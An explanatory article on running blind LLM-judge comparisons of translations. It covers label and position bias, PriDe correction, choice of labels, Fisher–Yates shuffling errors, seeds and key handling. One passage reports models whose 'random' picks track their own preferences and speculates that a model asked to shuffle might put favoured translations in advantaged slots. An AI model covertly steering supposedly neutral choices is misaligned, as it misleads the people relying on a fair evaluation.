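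|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| The same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

ARC is a test of school science. Shuffling the letters let B appear in any slot, so a preference for a slot could no longer show up as a preference for B. The unevenness hardly changed after the shuffling, but most of it disappeared when the letters were removed and only the slots remained. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were a main cause of the unevenness and that position bias was weaker and less regular.

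The removal test does not fully isolate the effect of the letters, because removing them also changed how the models answered. Without letters, GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen answer in full. For the open models, the researchers compared how probable each complete answer was, which usually lowered accuracy. The results also varied by model. Llama 30B remained clearly biased without letters, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on MMLU and ARC.

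Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test with 11 open models. The bias changed so differently from model to model that they called the test inconclusive. They then replaced the letters with common symbols ($, &, # and @) and with rare ones such as § and a Cyrillic letter, which have no natural order. Accuracy fell every time, and most models became more biased. Shuffling the rare symbols changed the bias unpredictably, and the researchers could not separate the bias caused by labels from the bias caused by slots.

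The groups probably disagree partly because they tested different models. Wei and colleagues found models of both kinds within a single family, so there may be no general answer to whether letters or slots matter more. The editor can use her four arrangements to find out which matters more for a particular judge and prompt.

Removing the letters doesn't always help either. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write multiple-choice questions and looked at where they put the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro favoured B and C, the Llama models often favoured A, and almost every model underused D. When the researchers asked for four answers without letters, the models put the correct one first more often. The letters had apparently suppressed a preference for the first position. Writing a question is a different task from judging one, but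 the result suggests that a comparison without labels may still be biased.

### Dividing out the label's advantage

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction called PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of each label as a product:

observed probability of a label ∝ prior for the label × preference for the text behind it

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The prior is the advantage a label has regardless of the text it stands for. PriDe estimates it by running the same question several times, moving the texts so that each appears under each label once. Multiplying A's probabilities across these versions includes the preference for each text exactly once. The same is true for B, so any difference between the two products must come from the labels.

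Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.90 when Model X's translation is A, and 0.50 when Model Y's is. B receives 0.10 and 0.50. With two versions, PriDe takes the square root of each product:

A: √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.67

B: √(0.10 × 0.50) = 0.22

Rescaled to add up to 1, the prior is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. For the next sentence, the editor asks only once, and the judge gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. She divides each figure by its prior:

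A: 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80

B: 0.40 ÷ 0.25 = 1.60

After rescaling, A has 0.33 and B has 0.67, so the corrected verdict is B. In practice, Zheng and colleagues average the prior over a small sample, such as 5% of the questions, and apply it to the rest. With four translations of each of 100 sentences, the editor would need four prompts for each of 5 sentences and one for each of the other 95, which makes 115 prompts in all. Rotating the translations for every sentence would take 400.

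The saving depends on the prior being about the same for every sentence. Zheng and colleagues found that a model's preferences were moderately similar across subjects, but a prior estimated from recipes might still not suit dialogue in a short story. PriDe also doesn't show whether the bias comes from the label or the position, because A is always first in the standard arrangement and its prior includes any advantage of the first slot. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a corrected verdict.

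The more practical difficulty is that PriDe needs the probability of every label, which a single written verdict doesn't show. Commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities, as Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models. The editor could instead ask such a service the same question many times and count the answers, but that would use up the prompts she had hoped to save.

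Label probabilities can mislead even when they are available. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) told several small open judges to answer with a single character, but some would often have started with an explanation instead. A program that compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels as the first token still gets a verdict, but a forced one. In 924 comparisons, a judge from the Qwen3 family would not have begun with a label in either order. Its forced verdict changed with the order in 89.7% of them, compared with 47.5% when it wrote its answer freely. In all but two of the changed cases, the forced verdict went to the first slot both times. A prior estimated from such forced verdicts would correct for a much stronger bias than the judge's written answers contain.

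### Labels in comparisons by a judge

The same experiment by Villuri and colleagues includes the most direct evidence that the type of label matters to a judge. Qwen3-8B compared pairs of answers from JudgeBench, the difficult set that Norman and colleagues also used, in both orders. Only the two labels differed:

| Labels | Share of verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 51.1% |
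| A and B | 70.0% |
| 1 and 2 | 78.3% |

If the judge's first token was a label, the researchers took it as the verdict. Otherwise, they let the judge write an answer. With the labels 1 and 2, the judge chose the same number in both orders for nearly four pairs out of five, regardless of what it labelled. The judge did better with X and Y, but it was still not reliable on these hard questions, since a coin toss would change 50% of the verdicts between orders. These results come from one small model, and the ranking of the labels could differ for another.

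Padolsey, in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, reports tests on larger commercial models for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Eight models chose between "Response A" and "Response B", and picked Response B, which came second, about 61% of the time. Small changes in label format, such as "(A)" instead of "Response A", could move this figure by 5 to 10 percentage points. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" or the symbol ❖ reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points. If that reduction applies to the average, the second response would still win about 54% to 57% of the time. The 61% combines the effects of position and letter, so the reduction with abstract labels is a better indication of what the letters contributed.

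Padolsey also tried telling the models to avoid position bias. With the labels (A) and (B), this increased their preference for the second option by more than 5 points. In one setup that had been fairly balanced, the share of A choices fell to 26.6%. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the answers were in random order and that it should consider them fairly, but its unevenness rose from 5.5 to 6.1 on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC. When they asked it to reason step by step first, the unevenness was still 4.5 on MMLU and 3.4 on ARC. Adding "judge fairly" to a prompt therefore may not reduce the bias.

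*GYROval* shows what can happen when nobody varies the labels. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios with two defensible choices, "Option 1" and "Option 2". A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on one side of a scale, such as secular rather than religious. A check of the wording could identify the counted side in 141 entries, and it was Option 2 in 129 of them. The order stayed fixed in the main tests, so a model that tends to choose Option 2 would appear more secular than it is. Asking each question 30 times or more, as the researchers did, doesn't correct this.

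They report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but they did not record the size of the effect. They plan to repeat some of the tests with the options swapped. Until then, we don't know how much of any model's score comes from the labels or positions. These scenarios, like good translations of the same sentence, have no answer key, so the measure of unevenness that Zheng and colleagues used can't be applied. The remaining test is to give each text each label equally often and see whether the labels win equally often.

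### Names as labels

Using people's names as labels can bias the verdict because a model may prefer some names to others, even though it is unlikely to confuse "Anna's version" with "Paul's version". In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three models compare CVs and attached the same CVs to different names. They chose names common among white Americans to avoid obvious differences in background. Claude 3 Haiku still picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%). To check that the names themselves were responsible, the researchers also swapped them while leaving the addresses and other personal details in place.

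The effect varied by model. GPT-4o-mini had no visible favourites when it compared three candidates at a time, and only a small preference when it compared two. Name bias was generally weaker than the effect of order, and a name on a CV identifies a person, whereas a label on a translation only tells it apart from the others. But a personal name could also lead the judge to assume a human made the translation, which would bring back the problem of stated origin. Names offer no advantage in return, since letters distinguish four translations just as well.

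### Numbers in longer lists

Researchers who use language models to rank search results often put 20 to 100 passages into one prompt, so they label them with numbers instead of letters. In *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters that these numbers follow the order of the list. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters ranked 100 passages for each of 43 queries, first with the numbers in sequence and then with numbers unrelated to position. With the unrelated numbers, ranking quality rose slightly for two models and fell for the third. Reversing the order of the passages had a larger effect, lowering one model's score by 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1.

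The models also rarely got the numbers wrong. With up to three retries, the program fell back on a default choice about once in 750 comparisons.

Models trained specifically for ranking can be more sensitive to labels. In *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025), RankZephyr's average score fell from 65.5 out of 100 to 61.8 when the identifiers were shuffled and to 60.1 when they were reversed. In the same tests, the model from *FIRST* (2024) lost 2.1 and 2.7 points, while a third model, ListT5, hardly changed. RankZephyr may have been trained on lists in which 1 always came first, which would explain its drop. The editor's judge is a general model, so the results of Li and colleagues are the better guide, though their lists were far longer than four translations.

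### Choosing labels for translations

None of these studies identifies a label that is neutral for every judge. The main options have different weaknesses:

| Labels | Advantages | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | familiar and easy to read | suggest grades and an order; judges often favour one letter |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | familiar, work for long lists | suggest a ranking; easy to confuse with ranks or scores in the answer |
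| Letters without an obvious order, such as K, P, T, W | short, and no letter has to come first | the judge may still favour one |
| Random numbers, such as 37 or 82 | work for long lists, say little about order | the larger number may look like a higher score; some numbers have associations |
| Symbols, such as § or ❖ | no order or grade | lowered accuracy in some models; hard to type and refer to |
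| Random codes, such as R7QK | practically unlimited supply | the judge may miscopy one or mix up two |
| Personal names | easy to tell apart | suggest a human translator; some names are favourites |

The evidence on symbols and codes is mixed. Alzahrani and colleagues found that symbols made most models worse, while Padolsey found that abstract labels helped. Padolsey's results are probably closer to what the editor would see, because they come from newer commercial models, whereas Alzahrani and colleagues used older open models and took the most probable symbol as the answer. Neither study tested translations.

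A model usually needs several tokens to write a long code like R7QK, and it can begin with the right characters and finish with those of another translation. Numbers can have the same problem on a smaller scale. *FIRST* uses the letters A to Z because its model splits numbers of more than one digit into several tokens, and the method has to read each passage's score from a single token. An editor using PriDe would have the same reason to prefer single letters.

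For four translations, letters without an obvious order, such as K and T, seem the best choice. They are short enough for the judge to copy correctly, and they can appear in any order without looking like a mistake, which makes it easier to vary label and slot independently. Putting B before A may itself reduce the judge's accuracy, as the shuffling test suggests. The editor should avoid X, Y and Z, which are the names of her models, and H and M, which could stand for "human" and "machine".

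She should also randomly reassign the letters for each sentence and count how often each one wins. Over 100 sentences, an unbiased judge would choose each of four letters about 25 times, and a count from 17 to 33 could easily be chance. If T wins 40 times, the judge probably favours it. She can then replace T with another letter and count again.

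## How to shuffle the translations: the Fisher–Yates algorithm and its common errors

To keep position bias from favouring one origin, the editor needs a shuffle that produces each of the 24 orders of her four translations with probability 1/24. For n translations, each of the n! orders must have probability 1/n!.

A correct shuffle makes all 24 orders equally likely, which takes more than putting each translation first a quarter of the time. Suppose the four translations were arranged in a ring and only the starting point was chosen at random. Only four orders would be possible: human–X–Y–Z, X–Y–Z–human, Y–Z–human–X and Z–human–X–Y. Each translation would take every slot equally often, but the other 20 orders would never occur. Model Y's translation would also come directly after Model X's in three prompts out of four, compared with one in four under a correct shuffle. If a translation looks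 better after a weak one, Y would gain or lose by following X so often.

*Verifying the Fisher-Yates Shuffle Algorithm in Dafny* (2025) states the 1/n! requirement formally and gives a computer-checked proof that the usual algorithm meets it. (Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker.) The formal statement assumes that all items are different, and the paper handles duplicates by attaching to each item its original position in the list. The editor needs to do the same, because two models may well return identical translations of a short sentence, and her key still has to distinguish them.

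### The algorithm

Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates published the method in a 1938 book of statistical tables, for use with pencil and paper. The user writes down the numbers from 1 to n, picks one using a table of random numbers, strikes it out and copies it to a new list, then repeats this with the remaining numbers until none are left. In 1964 Richard Durstenfeld published a version for computers, which swaps each chosen item to the end of the list and so needs no second list. Donald Knuth's textbook *The Art of Computer Programming* made it widely known.

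In Durstenfeld's version, the whole procedure takes three lines:

```
for i from n down to 2:
    j = a random whole number from 1 to i
    swap the translations in places i and j
```

If j equals i, the translation stays where it is. Suppose the editor's list starts in folder order and her three random draws are 2, 2 and 1:

| Step | Draw | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | human, X, Y, Z |
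| i = 4 | 2, from 1 to 4 | human, Z, Y, X |
| i = 3 | 2, from 1 to 3 | human, Y, Z, X |
| i = 2 | 1, from 1 to 2 | Y, human, Z, X |

The first draw put Model X's translation in slot 4, the second put Model Z's in slot 3, and the third put the human translation in slot 2. That left slot 1 for Model Y's translation.

The proof that this is fair has two parts. The first draw has 4 possible results, the second 3 and the third 2, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 sequences of draws. If each draw is fair, each sequence has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24.

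No two sequences of draws lead to the same order. The first draw determines which translation goes in the last slot, and no later step changes that slot, so two runs with different first draws end with different translations there. If the first draws agree but the second draws differ, the third slot differs, and if only the third draws differ, the second slot differs. The 24 sequences therefore give 24 different orders, and since only 24 orders exist, each comes from exactly one sequence. The same argument works for any n, because the number of sequences, n × (n − 1) × … × 2, equals n!, the number of orders.

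### Drawing from the wrong range

The algorithm is short enough that people write it from memory, and a slight change to the range of the draw spoils it.

A common incorrect version goes through the list from first to last and swaps the translation in each place with one drawn at random from the entire list. With three translations, it makes three draws with three possible results each, which gives 27 equally likely paths. There are 6 possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so the orders can't all be equally likely. Three of them have a probability of 4/27 (14.8%) and three have 5/27 (18.5%), instead of 1/6 (16.7%) each. Four translations give 256 paths for 24 orders, which don't divide evenly either.

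The opposite mistake is to draw j from 1 to i − 1, so that no translation can stay where it is. This is easy to do by accident, because some programming languages include the upper limit in a random range and others leave it out. The result is Sattolo's algorithm, which Sandra Sattolo published in 1986 for another purpose. It produces only orders in which all the items move round in a single cycle, which for four translations is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 of the 24 possible orders.

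These are the shares of prompts in which each translation would come first, if the list starts as human, X, Y, Z:

| Method | Human | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher–Yates | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Every draw from all four places | 25.0% | 29.3% | 24.6% | 21.1% |
| Sattolo's algorithm | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If a judge ignored the translations and always picked the first slot, a shuffle that drew each swap position from all four places would give Model X 293 wins in 1,000 and Model Z 211. With the same judge, the human translator would never win under Sattolo's algorithm.

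With two translations, Sattolo's algorithm always swaps them. An editor who stores X before Y would therefore send every prompt with Y first. She might not notice, since the prompts no longer follow the order in her folder, but the judge's slot bias would always favour the same model.

### Sorting in a random order

Another tempting shortcut is to shuffle with the sorting function that most programming languages provide. The function normally uses a comparison rule to decide which of two items comes first, and the programmer replaces that rule with a coin toss.

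*The bug in the random sort*, a programmer's blog post, explains what goes wrong with three items. The sort compares A with B, then the winner with C, and a coin toss decides each comparison. C needs to win only one toss to come first, so it does so half the time, while A and B each need to win two and come first a quarter of the time. More tosses wouldn't make the shuffle uniform, because after any fixed number of fair tosses, every probability is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2, such as 5/32. Each order should have a probability of 1/6 for three items or 1/24 for four, and neither can be written as such a fraction.

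In 2010 this mistake affected computers across Europe. To settle a competition case with the European Commission, Microsoft had agreed to show Windows users a choice of web browsers. It first proposed listing them alphabetically by maker, but IT World Canada reported that several rivals objected because Apple's Safari would get the favoured first place. The final agreement required a random order for the five leading browsers, but the Slovak technology site DSL.sk noticed that the order was far from random.

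Rob Weir (2010), in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, found a random comparison rule in the page's code. He ran the code 10,000 times in each of two browsers, then ran a Fisher–Yates shuffle for comparison. The table gives the share of runs in which each browser came last:

| Method | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Opera | Chrome | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparison, run in Internet Explorer | 50.3% | 12.5% | 25.4% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
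| Random comparison, run in Firefox | 5.9% | 6.2% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 53.2% |
| Fisher–Yates, run in Internet Explorer | 19.8% | 19.8% | 20.9% | 20.2% | 19.3% |

Some commentators suspected Microsoft of doing this on purpose, but Weir considered it a beginner's mistake. Microsoft soon confirmed to ITPro that it had changed the algorithm. The two browsers probably sorted lists by different methods, which would explain why the same code favoured different products. An editor who used this shortcut could change the bias in her results just by switching to another computer.

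The editor can also shuffle the translations correctly in a spreadsheet by putting a random number next to each one and sorting the rows by that number. Each translation keeps its number throughout the sort, so the comparisons never contradict one another. Only a tie could cause a slight bias, and ties almost never happen among four numbers with many digits. She could also write out all 24 orders and draw one at random. Both methods are slower than Fisher–Yates for long lists, but the difference doesn't matter for four translations.

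### Random numbers and seeds

The proof assumed fair draws, but even a correct algorithm can receive unfair ones. Many sources of random numbers supply bytes, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255. To choose among three places, a program may divide the byte by 3 and use the remainder. But 256 is not a multiple of 3, so 86 of the possible bytes give a remainder of 0, while only 85 give 1 and 85 give 2.

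Rejection sampling removes the bias by discarding the surplus values and drawing again. If the program rejects the byte 255, the other 255 values divide evenly into three groups of 85, and only one draw in 256, on average, has to be repeated. Similarly, someone using an ordinary die to choose among four places can roll again after a 5 or a 6.

For three places the bias is tiny, 33.6% against 33.2%, but it grows as the number of options approaches the number of values the random source can produce. If a program used one byte to choose among 100 search results, three byte values would give each remainder from 0 to 55 and only two would give each of the rest, so some results would be 50% more likely to be chosen than others.

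Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers and therefore the same shuffle, so a program can't produce more orders than there are seeds. A 32-bit seed has 4,294,967,296 possible values. These could in principle produce all 479,001,600 orders of twelve items, though some seeds lead to the same order. Thirteen items have 6,227,020,800 orders, so at least 31% of them can't be reached.

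The limit hardly matters for one comparison of translations. With four translations, there are about 179 million seeds for each possible order, and with nine there are almost 12,000. A program that starts from the same seed for every sentence is a greater danger, because it will produce the same order every time.

### Why a language model should not do the shuffling

The editor could also paste her translations into a chat window and ask the model to shuffle them. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested how well models shuffle lists of up to five numbers or words. They asked each model 100 separate times to shuffle the same list randomly, then compared the results with 10,000 true shuffles. A model failed on a list if its results were so uneven that a correct shuffle would almost never produce them.

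GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models didn't pass on any list. The four best models, which included DeepSeek V3.2 and the very small Llama 3.2 1B, passed on about 37% of the lists. Python's random number generator passed on every list. The test was lenient because it checked only which item came first, so passing doesn't show that a model produced all the orders equally often. The models ran with reasoning switched off.

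When a language model writes, a program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but those probabilities are rarely even. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked for a random digit from 0 to 9 and found that Qwen3-8B gave one digit 66% of the probability. The base version, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, gave no digit more than 14%. This may be why a large, well-trained assistant can shuffle worse than a small model.

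More recent models fail at even simpler choices. *Bongard* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max, Grok 4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick all answered "heads" 40 times out of 40 when asked to flip a coin. Forbidding the favourite answer only produces another. In a test by Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of its answers. Told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. The favourites can also change with the language of the prompt, as Coronado-Blázquez (2025) found in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*

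Language models are also biased when they choose among the letters A to D. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) had six models write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over the four letters. None of the six came close to an even spread. GPT-4o made B correct in 46.8% of its questions and D in 5.5%, while GPT-OSS-120B made C correct in 54.6% and A in 4.5%.

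A model's "random" choice can depend on how the list was arranged, which does more harm than unevenness unrelated to the translations. When Gu and colleagues asked for a random item from "left, right, up, down, fire", the model tended to choose "up". After they moved "up" and "down" to the front, it tended to choose "left" and "right". If the editor always pastes the human translation first, a shuffle based on the model's choices would still link that translation's position to its origin.

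A model's choice can also depend on how highly it rates the options. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities and then, in separate conversations, pick one of two "completely at random" for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. The correlation was still 0.53 when the model had a tool that returned the exact time, which it used in every answer. It often decided which activity an even or odd digit stood for only after seeing the time. With a coin-flip tool, which leaves less room for interpretation, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

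A model has to read the translations to shuffle them, so it could put the ones it prefers in particular slots. If the judge then favoured those slots, its slot bias would give those translations extra wins. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with translations.

Showing a model its earlier choices makes the totals more even, but it doesn't make the choices random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six recent models choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row. When the probabilities were equal and Gemma 4 could see its previous choices, all 48 of its sequences contained exactly five of each letter. A fair coin would produce about 12 such sequences out of 48. Most of the models got even totals by switching letters almost every time.

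Access to real random numbers largely solved the problem. The models in Foster's task could reason before answering, but without a random-number tool they missed the stated probabilities by 16 to 19 percentage points on average. With the tool, the error fell to between 1 and 3 points, about what chance alone would produce.

A model that can run code may therefore shuffle correctly, but the editor would have to check the seed. When Gu and colleagues tested Gemini models, the models usually wrote a suitable Python program, but the environment that ran it apparently started from the same seed each time, so the results repeated. Telling the models to set a new seed from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 did not always follow the instruction. Asking a model to make up the seed brings back the original problem. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic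 Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that seeds written by Claude Opus 4.6 often began with the same characters.

It is safer to shuffle the translations outside the conversation. A language model can write the program, but the editor should run it herself and give the judge only the finished order. Python's built-in `random.shuffle` uses the Fisher–Yates method, so she may not need to write her own shuffle.

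### Testing the shuffle

She can test her program without using the judge, so she can easily run many trials. She runs the shuffle 10,000 times from the same starting list and counts how often each translation lands in each slot. This gives a table of 16 counts, each of which should be about 2,500.

Even a correct shuffle won't produce exactly 2,500 in every cell. A chi-squared test measures whether the differences are larger than chance would explain. For this table, the formula is:

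statistic = (n − 1)/n × the sum over all cells of (count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

With four translations, the factor at the front is 3/4, and the result has (4 − 1)² = 9 degrees of freedom. A correct shuffle gives a result above 16.9 in only 5% of such tests. If the editor gets a higher figure, she should run the test again, and if the second figure is also high, she should look for a mistake in the program.

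Standard software leaves out the factor (n − 1)/n because it assumes that the entries in the table are independent. But each shuffle of four translations adds four entries at once, one in each row and column. Without the correction, a fair shuffle of four translations would fail the test about 18% of the time instead of 5%. Weir used the uncorrected test on his Fisher–Yates results for five browsers and got 21.8. A fair shuffle would give a value at least that high 15% of the time. The correction lowers the statistic to 17.5 and raises the probability to 36%. It doesn't change his verdict on Microsoft's code, which had a statistic of over 13,000.

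The number of trials matters much more. For the faulty program that draws from all four places, the statistic would average about 248 after 10,000 shuffles but only about 11 after 100, so an editor who checked only the orders of her 100 sentences would probably miss the fault. Even 10,000 trials won't reveal the difference between 86, 85 and 85 cases, though a bias that small would hardly affect her results.

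Other faults can pass the test however many times the editor runs it. The ring of four orders puts every translation in every slot equally often, so its counts look perfect. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that process video and sound, reports that its shuffle of six answer options gave each position 16.7%, to within 1.2 percentage points. This check is useful but can't rule out such a pattern. The editor can detect one by counting complete orders instead of slots. Each of the 24 orders should occur about 417 times in 10,000 shuffles. The ordinary chi-squared test then applies without the correction, with 23 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 35.2.

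Counting how often each order appears does not check the sequence in which the orders come. A program that worked through the 24 orders in a fixed cycle would pass, even though its next order would be predictable. If the sentences also followed a pattern, such as dialogue alternating with description, certain orders could always fall on the same kind of sentence. She can look for such a cycle by counting how often each order follows each of the others.

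These counts can all miss a repeated seed. If the editor runs 10,000 shuffles in one go, the generator's state changes after each shuffle and the results look random. But if her actual program restarts with the same seed for every sentence, it produces the first of those shuffles every time. She should therefore test the program the way she will use it, restarting it before each shuffle if it will restart for each sentence.

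## From shuffled list to prompt and back: labels, seeds and the key

The editor first strips greetings, notes and stray formatting from the four translations of the letter sentence, without changing their wording. Her program stores them in a fixed order (human, X, Y, Z) and applies the correct shuffle to that list. If the draws are 2, 2 and 1, as in the earlier example, the result is Y, human, Z, X.

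A second shuffle, with draws of its own, assigns the labels. It starts from K, P, T, W, and draws of 3, 1 and 2 turn this into W, P, K, T. The translation in the first slot therefore becomes Translation W, the next one Translation P, and so on. Because the two draws are independent, any of the 24 orders can occur with any of the 24 arrangements of letters, which makes 576 possible prompts. The program writes down the one it drew:

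| Slot | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | Model Y |
| 2 | P | Human translator |
| 3 | K | Model Z |
| 4 | T | Model X |

This table is the key for the sentence. The judge receives only the following:

```
Source text: Der Brief kam, als niemand mehr mit ihm rechnete.

Translation W: The letter came when nobody was counting on it any longer.
Translation P: The letter came when everyone had given up on it.
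Translation K: By the time the letter arrived, no one was still waiting for it.
Translation T: The letter arrived when no one was expecting it anymore.

Compare the translations for accuracy and style. Then write the four
letters on the last line, from best to worst, and nothing else on that line.
```

Suppose the last line of the answer is "T, P, K, W". The program looks up each letter in the key and gets X, human, Z, Y.

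The separate last line matters because the judge's comments will mention several letters, and a program that took the first one it found would often record the wrong winner. In *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026), a benchmark for translation between Japanese and English, the judge similarly writes its analysis first and then puts A or B alone between two markers.

For a whole test, the procedure looks like this:

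```
start one random generator for the run

for each item:
    order  = shuffle(human, X, Y, Z)
    labels = shuffle(K, P, T, W)
    for each slot s:
        key[item][labels[s]] = (s, order[s])
        add "Translation", labels[s] and the text of order[s] to the prompt
save the key where the judge cannot read it

for each item:
    send the prompt in a new conversation and save the answer unaltered
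    check that the last line names each label exactly once

when all the answers are in:
    for each item:
        replace each label on the last line with its origin in key[item]
```

The program makes all its random draws before it sends anything. If a request fails, the program can resend the same prompt without drawing again, so a failure can't change the order for that item or any later one.

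The editor looks up the origins last because she still has decisions to make after the judge answers. One answer may name only three letters, and another may call two translations equally good. If she already knows which reading of the answer would help her own translator, she may choose it without meaning to. Researchers delay this step with human raters too. In *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026), a study of simultaneous interpreting, two raters scored a mix of human and machine transcripts. They learned which system was which only after the blind scoring, when they checked whether faulty speech recognition had caused the machines' major errors. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the examiner marked exam papers labelled only with codes from S001 to S060, and matched the codes to students after the examiner and the AI had both finished a first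 round.

### A fresh shuffle for each item

If the editor shuffles only once and uses the order Y, human, Z, X for all 100 sentences, Model Y keeps the first slot for the entire test, even though every origin had the same chance of getting it. A judge that always picked the first slot would then choose Y all 100 times. With a fresh shuffle for each sentence, it would choose Y about 25 times.

The number of shuffles therefore matters more than the number of sentences. Suppose the editor has 1,000 sentences from ten chapters and shuffles once per chapter. The human translation would never come first in 5.6% of such tests, and it would come first in at least half of the chapters in 7.8%. Keeping the same order for longer can be justified. Flückiger and colleagues, for example, kept each system in one column throughout a text so that the text read naturally. But each text then counts as one item,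 so the editor needs many texts.

A fixed assignment also lets a judge carry an opinion from one item to the next. *ScholarPeer* (2026) has people compare AI-written reviews of research papers and instructs them not to assume that one slot always holds the same model. A language model that gets each sentence in a new conversation has no earlier items in its context. But if the editor puts ten sentences into one prompt to save money, the model can detect that Translation P is always the free one, so she should reshuffle both order and labels for each sentence.

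Ready-made tools can randomise the order of texts in a pair. The function described in *randomize pair order*, for the statistics language R, takes a table of writing samples and randomly swaps or keeps the two texts independently in each row.

### One seed for the run or one for each item

In the procedure above, the editor sets the seed once and the generator continues from item to item. Anyone who has the seed, the program and the list of items can reproduce every order. But the draws for an item depend on how many items came before it. If the editor deletes the third sentence, all the later sentences get new orders, and verdicts on them may change for that reason alone.

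The alternative is to derive a separate seed from each item, so that adding or removing other items doesn't change the order of its texts. Arize's *Pairwise Evaluator*, a documentation page for the company's testing tool Phoenix, has complete code for comparing a model's output with a reference answer this way. The program joins the two texts and computes their SHA-256 hash, a long number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. If its first eight digits form an odd number, the program swaps the texts. The judge sees them as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", and the program uses the recorded swap to convert the judge's answer back to "output" or "reference".

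This policy has its own drawbacks. Every repeat of a comparison uses the same order, so ten runs reveal no more about position bias than one. The order also depends on the exact wording, so correcting a typing error can reverse it.

Arize's TypeScript version uses a much simpler hash. Its arithmetic means that the program swaps the two texts exactly when they contain, together, an even number of characters with odd character codes, such as *a*, *c* and *e*. The sentences by Model X and Model Y contain 52, so the program would swap them. Changing "came" to "arrived" in Y's sentence reduces the count to 51, and the program would no longer swap them. Over many texts the two orders should still come up about equally often, but the Python and TypeScript versions will disagree on roughly half of all pairs.

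The editor can avoid these problems by computing the seed from a secret phrase, the sentence number and the repetition number. Correcting the text then doesn't change the order, and each repetition gets a new random draw. The secret phrase prevents anyone who has the program, including a judge that can run code, from working out the key in advance.

Whichever policy she chooses, she must not reset the same seed before every item, which would give all 100 sentences the same order.

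Resetting the seed between the two shuffles of a single item is just as bad and harder to notice. The labels then move in the same way as the translations. If human, X, Y, Z becomes Y, human, Z, X, then K, P, T, W becomes T, K, W, P. The human translation gets K, X gets P, Y gets T and Z gets W, and any other seed would give the same pairs. The order could therefore vary from sentence to sentence while the human translation was labelled K every time.

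### Information that reaches the judge by another route

A file name such as "story_modelX_final" can reveal a translation's origin even when the prompt contains no names. Popov's experiments, described earlier, showed that a file name alone can shift a score. Word-processor files and PDFs can also carry an author's name in their properties. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), in which experts ranked AI-written survey articles, removed method names and file identifiers from the complete PDFs, changed the labels from topic to topic and stored the mapping separately. The editor's texts are short, so she can copy them into the prompt as plain text instead of attaching files.

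Scores and earlier verdicts can also influence a judge, even if they don't identify anyone. The human annotators in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) did not see the models' names, the automated scores or one another's judgements. A 2026 audit of translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, was less strict about hiding such information.

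For that audit, reported in *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four language models translate 1,700 passages. They gave each translation a "drift" score, which is its distance from the centre of three published human translations, relative to the human translations' own distances from that centre. Three other models then judged the 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5. Each prompt contained one translation and did not name the model that produced it. The rate of major errors rose from 7.9% for drift between 1.5 and 2.0 to 51.6% for drift above 3.0, and the paper concludes that drift predicts serious errors.

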